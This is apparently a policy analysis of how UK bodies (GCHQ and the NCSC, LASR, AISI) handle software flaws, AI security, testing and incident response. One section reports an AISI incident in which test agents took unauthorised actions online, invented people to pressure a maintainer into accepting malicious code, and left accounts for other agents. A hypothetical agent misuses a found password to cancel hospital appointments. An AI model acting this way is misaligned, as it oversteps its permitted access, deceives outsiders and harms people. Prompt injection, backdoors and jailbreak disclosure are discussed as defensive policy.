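GCHQ looks for flaws in other people's software. If it tells the maker about a flaw, that can make everyone who uses the product safer. If it keeps quiet, it may be able to use the flaw to read a terrorist's messages, but criminals may find it too. GCHQ and the NCSC (2018) published the procedure for making this choice, called the Equities Process.

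Their default is to tell the maker. Euronews (2018) reported that the NCSC would announce a flaw publicly after a repair was available and keep one confidential only in rare cases. According to Tech Monitor, GCHQ must find "a clear and overriding national security benefit" to keep a flaw secret. There are three levels of decision:

1. A technical panel of experts from across the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC, considers the flaw.
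2. The GCHQ Equity Board decides harder cases. A senior civil servant, usually from the NCSC, chairs it, and other departments can take part.
3. An oversight committee under the NCSC's chief executive checks that the process is working and advises the chief executive on the cases that reach the top.

The panels consider how useful the flaw is for intelligence, whether anyone can repair it and how likely others are to find it. ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* reports that they review every decision to keep a flaw secret within twelve months, or sooner if they learn something new. This limits how long a bad decision can go unexamined, though the panels can renew it each year.

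Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, defended the process in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, where he said it was "naïve" to think that Britain should disclose every flaw. The process gives people with a defensive job a strong say, but the NCSC's chief executive reports to the director of GCHQ, whose other staff want to use the flaws. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), led by a senior judge, provides some independent oversight. IPCO's *The Equities Process* describes GCHQ's task as reaching "rational, evidence-based decisions".

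In SecurityWeek, Townsend quoted the NCSC's promise to disclose flaws that outsiders report to it and to exempt them from GCHQ's process for deciding whether to keep a flaw secret. Without that promise, fewer researchers would be likely to report flaws.

#### How often it discloses

GCHQ does not publish the share of flaws it discloses. Punchline Gloucester's *GCHQ doesn’t always tell companies about vulnerable software* quotes a statement in which GCHQ mentioned reporting flaws to the makers of every major mobile platform. In 2016 its information security arm told the news site Motherboard that it had disclosed more than 20 flaws so far that year. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many it kept secret, since 20 disclosures would be 91% of 22 flaws but 10% of 200.

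The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its own review. That figure doesn't show how long the agency used a flaw before reporting it, or whether the rest were the most dangerous ones.

Individual disclosures can also be ambiguous. After GCHQ reported one flaw to Microsoft, Lawfare suggested three explanations: GCHQ had found the flaw and reported it, had used it until an opponent captured it, or had caught somebody else using it. Lawfare thought all three reflected well on GCHQ, but only the first would suggest that it strongly favoured defence.

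#### Weaknesses in AI models

In 2018, GCHQ and the NCSC wrote about finding weaknesses in "all manner of technologies", wording broad enough to include AI. But chatbots were not yet common, and GCHQ does not appear to have explained how it treats a weakness in an AI model.

A hidden backdoor would fit the process fairly well, because the usual questions about intelligence value and the risk to the public would apply. Suppose GCHQ discovered a phrase that made a popular open model leak its users' files. Publishing the phrase would let companies block it or stop using the model. GCHQ could instead keep the phrase secret and use it against a hostile state that ran the same model, but British companies would remain exposed.

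Prompt injection is a poor fit for GCHQ's process for deciding whether to disclose flaws, because no fix can remove it completely. Levy accepted that GCHQ might keep a flaw secret if disclosing it would make a product's users less safe, and this might apply to a particularly effective new form of prompt injection. But many people are looking for such attacks, so a new one may not stay secret for long. GCHQ could make the process more useful for AI by saying whether it covers jailbreaks, backdoors and ways to steal models, and it could do so without mentioning any particular weakness.

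### The encryption warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use, but it did not describe the discoveries. Two days earlier Anthropic had published research on a theoretical quantum attack on the newer "post-quantum" encryption, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. It was unclear whether the warning was about this research.

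The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, answered that question the next day. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports him saying that the discovery was new and valid, and concerned other algorithms that were already in use. He said there was "no immediate threat", that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and that people need not worry about their bank accounts. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer. The NCSC had heard of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and he referred to the NSA any questions about who had made it and why the details were secret.

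Anthropic and OpenAI soon answered the first of those questions, announcing in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found the weaknesses. The companies would not publish their methods and planned to change their own systems by mid-2027, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). They also recommended that others move to post-quantum encryption faster, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026).

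| Subject | What officials or the companies disclosed | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| The discovery | It exists, is new and is valid | Nothing |
| Who made it | Unreleased models at two companies | Nothing, without access to the models |
| Algorithms | Some in current use | Nothing, without their names |
| Danger | No immediate threat | Only whether attacks appear later |
| Britain's preparations | Post-quantum encryption protects about 70% of internet traffic | Much of it: internet companies publish their own figures |
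| What to do | Move the highest-priority systems by the end of 2030 | Whether organisations meet the deadline |

The NCSC's confirmation was useful because British organisations learned from it that the problem was real and separate from Anthropic's published research. It was not fully independent, since the information came from Washington. Whitehouse's statement that the discovery was valid implies that somebody qualified had checked it, but no outside cryptographer could repeat the check.

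Withholding the method was probably right for the time being. Replacing encryption takes years, and an attacker who stores messages today may be able to read them once a better attack is available. The practical advice also did not depend on the details, since organisations already had a timetable, and Whitehouse stressed that the deadlines "aren't optional".

The argument for secrecy weakens with time. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, invented the encryption method now known as RSA. Three researchers in the United States invented it independently and published it in 1977, but GCHQ did not disclose Cocks's work until 1997. GCHQ's lead lasted only four years, and the American researchers had no AI to help them. If models at two companies can find weaknesses in today's encryption, models in other countries may soon find them too, especially now that people know there is something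 to look for.

The companies could make their claims easier to check without disclosing everything. They could publish a cryptographic hash of their full results now, which would reveal nothing about the method but would let anyone confirm, once the results were published, that they had not been changed. If the attack is practical, outsiders could also create a test key and ask the companies to break it. That would be more convincing, but it would show which algorithm is weak.

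### How open AISI is

AISI is much more open than GCHQ, but The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. During the reporter's visit, AISI staff got a chatbot to produce a recipe for anthrax. The newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot, so readers learned that a system had failed but not which one to avoid or which company to ask whether it was now safe.

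Few people would want AISI to publish instructions for exploiting a flaw in an AI system. AISI also has reason to keep some of its test questions secret, because a developer could train a model on them and make it look safer or more capable than it is. Hiding a company's name for months after it has had time to fix a problem is harder to defend, because this protects the company's reputation more than the public.

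AISI's researchers are not told how the leading models are trained, according to The New York Times, so even they have to judge a model largely by its behaviour. Because developers give access voluntarily, AISI also has reason not to upset them by publishing too much.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested models for two years before it published its first overall account of the trends, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*. It can report on a single model much more quickly, and published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model.

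| | GCHQ and the NCSC | LASR | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of Information Act | Does not apply | Applies to the civilian departments and universities, not to Plexal | Applies through the Cabinet Office |
| Money | One public total for all three intelligence agencies | Public initial grant, no breakdown | Public funding figures |
| Findings | Conclusions and advice, without most of the evidence | Few papers that name LASR | Many papers and test results; others go only to companies and agencies |
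| Contracts | Mostly secret | Some names of firms, few sums | Public notices for at least some work |

DSIT's tender notice *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* shows that AISI wanted outside help to test models' ability to hack and to act on their own. A hostile state might learn from a similar GCHQ notice which abilities GCHQ lacked.

Outsiders can also check some of AISI's results by giving similar tasks to models already on sale, but nobody outside government can run a comparable check on the NCSC's judgement that China intends to use AI against British infrastructure.

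AISI's secret results may get less scrutiny from Parliament than GCHQ's. The Intelligence and Security Committee can see classified material but mainly oversees the intelligence agencies, while the select committees that question AISI's directors normally cannot see it. Ministers could ask the Intelligence and Security Committee to examine AISI's classified work as well. AISI could also publish a list of every model it has tested, with the date and subject of each test, and mark the results it is withholding, so that MPs at least know how much they are not seeing.

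## Separate bodies or one: how the work is divided and joined

No single parliamentary committee sees all of this work, and no single minister is responsible for it. The Foreign Secretary answers for GCHQ and LASR, the Cabinet Office is responsible for AISI, and DCMS is responsible for cyber security policy. Some observers suspect that LASR and AISI duplicate each other's work, as *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security* suggested at LASR's launch. If the two bodies are competing for the same few engineers, the public may pay for both and get little extra work.

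Defenders of the arrangement reply that securing AI systems, advising the public and testing frontier models require different staff, security clearances and partners.

### The remits side by side

| | NCSC | LASR | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | How can British organisations protect themselves? | How can researchers and companies make AI systems secure? | What can the most capable models do, and can people control them? |
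| Object studied | Attackers, and networks and software of all kinds | Weaknesses in AI systems, from training data to agents | Frontier models and their safeguards |
| Client | Public bodies, companies and the general public | Intelligence agencies, and firms that make or buy AI | Ministers, allied governments and model developers |
| Published output | Advice, warnings and forecasts | Start-up programmes, and few papers that name LASR | Test results, research papers and free software |
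| Legal power over AI developers | None | None | None |

The defenders are mostly right about staff and clients. A company hit by ransomware needs someone who has dealt with dozens of similar attacks, and AISI doesn't hire people for that. Clearances matter too. GCHQ generally recruits only British citizens, while ordinary civil service jobs are also open to Irish and most Commonwealth citizens, among others. AI researchers come from all over the world, so moving AISI into GCHQ would probably reduce the number it could hire.

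Combining the three would create a larger body that still could not order a developer to do anything.

### Where the work overlaps

The clearest overlap is in the security of AI agents. The NCSC helped write the Five Eyes guidance on agents in May 2026, and its *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) discusses using them for defence. LASR devoted its first start-up programme to agents. AISI tests what agents can do and publishes guidelines on sandboxes.

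These efforts can complement one another. To keep an agent away from its bank account, a company needs advice on which permissions to remove, a product that enforces the limits, and evidence on whether a capable model can get round them. The NCSC could supply the advice, LASR's start-ups the product, and AISI the evidence. The overlap would become wasteful if the NCSC and AISI published conflicting advice on sandboxes, or if a start-up spent ten weeks on a defence that AISI already knew how to beat.

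The two bodies' work overlaps more awkwardly in threat assessment. The AI Security Institute (AISI) planned to study which organisations are most vulnerable to attacks that use AI, and how AI affects the balance between attackers and defenders. The NCSC's forecasts already address both questions, and its analysts know more about actual victims. AISI planned to consult cyber experts, which is sensible but means it relies on the NCSC's knowledge.

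Both LASR and AISI also fund outside research. In July 2025, AISI opened a fund of more than £15 million for work on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. Plexal has described LASR and AISI as "technical convenors" that can direct research money towards practical problems. An academic who studies how to keep AI agents under control might reasonably apply to either, and would benefit from a single list of what each will fund.

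Businesses sometimes get the same message from both ministers and the NCSC, which does little harm as long as the two agree. In April 2026 ministers wrote an open letter to business leaders that relied on AISI's tests, while the NCSC's chief executive published his own letter in the Financial Times, according to WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. Ministers recommended the same precautions against AI cyber threats as against traditional attacks.

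### Joint work so far

AISI was one of LASR's launch partners. The bodies have disclosed little about secondments, so their joint projects are better evidence of how closely they work together.

In September 2025 the NCSC and AISI proposed that AI developers treat failures of AI safeguards much as software makers treat security flaws. Good practice for a researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software is to report it privately, give the maker time to fix it and then publish. AI developers could likewise invite outsiders to report jailbreaks, and perhaps pay for the best reports. The proposal drew on the NCSC's long experience of handling reported flaws and AISI's experience of breaking safeguards.

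The comparison is imperfect. A software maker can usually reproduce a flaw, repair it and check the repair, but a jailbreak may succeed only one time in five, and a slightly reworded version may still work after the developer has blocked the original. It may also work on several companies' models, so the researcher has to decide whom to tell. Even so, a developer that receives reports will learn about more of its weaknesses than one that discourages them.

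The Zero Energy test was probably the best example of cooperation without a merger. The NCSC helped design it and turned the result into advice on the day AISI published it. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarised that advice as reducing what an organisation exposes to the internet and installing patches within hours.

### Using frontier models to defend government systems

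The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), a partnership between the NCSC and DSIT, brought several bodies together to test AI for cyber defence. GC3's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes the first pilot, in which nine government organisations spent a month looking for flaws in government code. They met in person each week with specialists from AISI and the NCSC.

They scanned only code that departments had already published. This code had been through checks before publication, and the teams could send it to a model's developer without revealing anything secret. GC3 mentioned Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 as recent advances but did not list the models that each team used. It let the teams build their own tools, and described three designs:

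- One team passed each collection of code through six AI agents in turn, with each agent challenging the previous one's conclusions. In one case an agent downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. A member of the team then checked every line and dealt with false alarms.
- Another team ran conventional scanning tools first and gave a model the ranked results as leads. The model read the code, looked for ways to combine small flaws into a route of attack, and then checked whether each finding was viable.
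- A third department turned an audit of hundreds of services into five reusable sets of instructions for Claude, so that different people would check code in the same way.

The teams reported 407 findings. The critical ones could have let an attacker get round a login, reach private data or run programs on government systems. Departments already knew about some of the 407 and had other protections in place. GC3 found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of them.

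One flaw was in an automated process that supported an important digital service. The process ran on GitHub, the site where developers share code, which limits what happens automatically when an unknown person proposes a change. But this one started when somebody commented on a proposed change, so the limits didn't apply. It then copied unchecked text from the comment into a step that could run it as a program, the same underlying mistake as in MathGPT. A stranger could have used a comment to steal the process's secret keys, and might then have been able to tamper with the service's code.

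The teams spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. That excludes staff time, which was probably the larger cost. If checking and repairing each finding took a specialist three hours at £50 an hour, labour would come to about £61,000, nearly five times the token bill. Checking false alarms would add to this. GC3 did not publish the number of false alarms, but it warned that agents produce possible findings far faster than people can check them, and that poor filtering overloads security teams.

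GC3 concluded that the design of the process mattered more than the choice of model, which matched AISI's research. The pilot only weakly supports this conclusion, because the teams designed their own methods and GC3 did not report comparing several models on the same code. GC3 also did not report how many of the 407 flaws conventional scanners would have found on their own, though it said that the models, unlike scanners, could trace a flaw from one service to another.

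In October the Cabinet Office announced that two pilots had helped to identify and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. The first pilot produced 407 findings, which leaves roughly 600 for the second, whose design the Cabinet Office did not describe in the announcement. GC3 had planned a second phase with more departments, more models and code that is not public. The total counts only potential vulnerabilities, and "fix" may overstate what was done about them. After the first pilot, GC3 said that departments had dealt with every critical weakness and were prioritising serious flaws that attackers could exploit, but it did not say that they had repaired all 407.

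Extending the work to private code is harder, because a department has to trust the model's developer with code that attackers have never seen. Weaknesses can also come from mistakes in a system's settings. In a separate two-week exercise, AISI used frontier models to look for such mistakes in its own cloud systems, as described in its *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*.

Finding more flaws is useful only if departments can keep up with the repairs. Muncaster reports that the AI minister, Narayan, said a central monitoring service had helped cut the time departments took to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. If the models found several times as many flaws, repair times could easily rise again.

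### When AISI's own agents misbehaved

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges in which seven models made 122 attempts. In ten of those attempts, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

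In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. An agent also left messages and accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used.

AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The researchers had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, as in other tests. They had no real-time monitoring system. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It informed GitHub and the people affected, and planned an independent review by METR.

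The incident could be used to argue for or against a merger. The NCSC specialises in watching for unusual network traffic, and closer ties might have led AISI to install live monitoring sooner. But in a merged body, the people responsible for investigating AI incidents would have been investigating their own colleagues. AISI's choice of an outside reviewer suggests that it saw value in some independence.

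### Planning for agent incidents

In October Narayan announced that DCMS, the NCSC and AISI would develop ways to contain and respond to incidents caused by AI agents. The Cabinet Office said such an incident could develop faster and spread more widely than those governments are used to. Narayan would also lead the search for weaknesses in government systems, with the security minister, Dan Jarvis, and the cyber minister at DCMS, Liz Lloyd. Jarvis was to lead a wider programme on cyber defence. Ministers have promised a National Cyber Action Plan for 9 December.

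Richard Wainwright of the security company Okta wanted the government to consider requiring "kill switches" for agents. A switch would work best when the agent depends on a developer's servers, because the developer can close the account. It would not stop an open model running on an attacker's own computers. Stopping an agent also isn't enough to undo what it has done. After AISI's incident, staff still had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind.

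#### The AI Taskforce

Burnham set up an AI Taskforce in July 2026 and put it in the same office as AISI. The taskforce directs the government's AI strategy and promotes the use of AI in public services. Vallance chairs it and reports to Burnham, while the taskforce itself reports to Narayan and the head of the civil service. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) compares the taskforce to the Vaccines Taskforce of the Covid-19 pandemic, a small unit with direct access to the prime minister.

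The link with AISI is partly through one person, Jade Leung. She had been both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, and became AISI's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This gives AISI a say in strategy decisions, though Leung was also giving up full-time government work.

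Putting AISI close to the prime minister makes its warnings harder to ignore. The risk is that an office responsible for spreading AI also controls the institute that warns about it. AISI's directors wrote frankly to Burnham in November, which is reassuring, but he already shared many of their concerns. A better test of this arrangement would be a warning that threatened one of the taskforce's projects.

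The NCSC and LASR still answer to the Foreign Secretary, so the taskforce does not unite the bodies. Burnham's new cabinet committee may be a better place to settle disputes among ministers, but it is unlikely to manage an incident hour by hour.

### Who would do what in an incident

The response to one attack showed how part of the system works. On the night of 26 November, the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, detected an attempt to break into its systems. It took services offline and worked with the NCSC and GC3, according to Pylas (2026), in *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*. Payments continued. Burnham told MPs that the attack was AI-enabled, but Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, noted that he did not say whether AI had helped human hackers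 or an AI agent had carried out the attack itself.

Burnham could order an investigation and a review of every department's defences because the victim was part of the government. Doing the same would be harder if an agent caused trouble across several organisations.

Suppose a software company supplies an appointments system to hospital trusts. The company uses an AI agent, built on an American developer's model, to find and repair faults. One Friday evening the agent finds an old password for a trust's live system. It uses the password to test a repair on real records and cancels several hundred appointments, then does the same at two other trusts.

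| Task | Who would do it | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | The trusts, perhaps when patients complain, or the developer if its monitoring works | No public body monitors companies' agents |
| Advise the trusts | The NCSC, with the health service's own cyber staff | The incident may look like an ordinary break-in |
| Test the model | AISI | It needs the software company's logs and the developer's help |
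| Order the trusts to improve security | The health department, under the NIS Regulations | The order would not bind the developer |
| Order the software company to stop using patients' data | The Information Commissioner's Office | It can act only on personal data, and perhaps too slowly |
| Order the developer to suspend the model | Nobody, under ordinary powers | Ministers could only ask |
| Warn other users of the agent | The NCSC | It may not know who they are |

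LASR would have no part in the response, though it might later fund research on agents that misuse passwords. Ministers can make temporary regulations in an extreme emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but cancelled appointments at three trusts would be very unlikely to qualify. An American developer also might not comply with such regulations.

Progress in the first few hours would probably depend on how quickly the NCSC realised it was not looking for a human intruder. The password was genuine, so the trusts' records might show only an authorised user making strange changes. The software company's logs would show the agent's steps, but its staff might not look at them until Monday. AISI could then help work out whether the agent was likely to try the same thing elsewhere.

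A merger might speed up the call from the NCSC to AISI. A joint on-call team with an agreed rule on when to involve AISI might do the same and would be much cheaper. Neither would allow anyone to demand the logs or suspend the model. That requires new powers, some of which the proposed incident-reporting law might provide.

### Evidence that would favour merger or separation

The NCSC is the best precedent for a merger. In 2015 George Osborne, then chancellor, complained about the "alphabet soup" of agencies protecting Britain online, and the following year the government combined several of them into the NCSC. This gave companies one official source of advice. But those agencies already did similar work, and none of them relied on AI developers for access to unreleased models.

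Reorganising also has drawbacks. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reports that nearly two months after Burnham broke up DSIT, ministers admitted that parts of the old department had not yet been reassigned. AISI had to move in the same summer that it was dealing with its own incident. A second move would need to bring a clear benefit.

The government could measure part of that benefit with timed exercises based on incidents like the one at the hospital trusts. Observers would record when the NCSC first suspected an agent, when it called AISI and when AISI had the information it needed. The bodies would then agree a joint procedure and try a different incident. If they still lost hours passing information to each other, that would favour a merger, but a merger would do little good if most of the delay came from waiting for the companies.

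Someone with access to all three bodies' plans could test the complaint about duplication by auditing their projects for cases where two bodies had studied the same question about the same system without knowing about each other's work. Testing a model twice is not necessarily wasteful, because independent testers can catch each other's mistakes, but funding nearly identical research by accident would be harder to defend.

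Evidence about trust could favour keeping the bodies separate. AISI could anonymously survey applicants and staff on whether they would work for an intelligence agency, and check how many would be eligible. Developers would probably say they prefer a civilian tester whether or not they do, so what they do is better evidence. If they already let AISI see models or safeguards on condition that it does not pass the details to GCHQ, Britain could lose that access in a merger.

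The case for merging may differ for each pair of bodies. AISI and the NCSC have different clients and have worked well together on Zero Energy, so there is little reason to merge them unless exercises reveal serious delays. LASR and AISI both fund outside researchers, and a shared application process could reduce duplication without moving staff. The Prime Minister's Office said in November that the Budget had added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Ministers could make some of that money conditional on the bodies publishing a joint plan for who does what.
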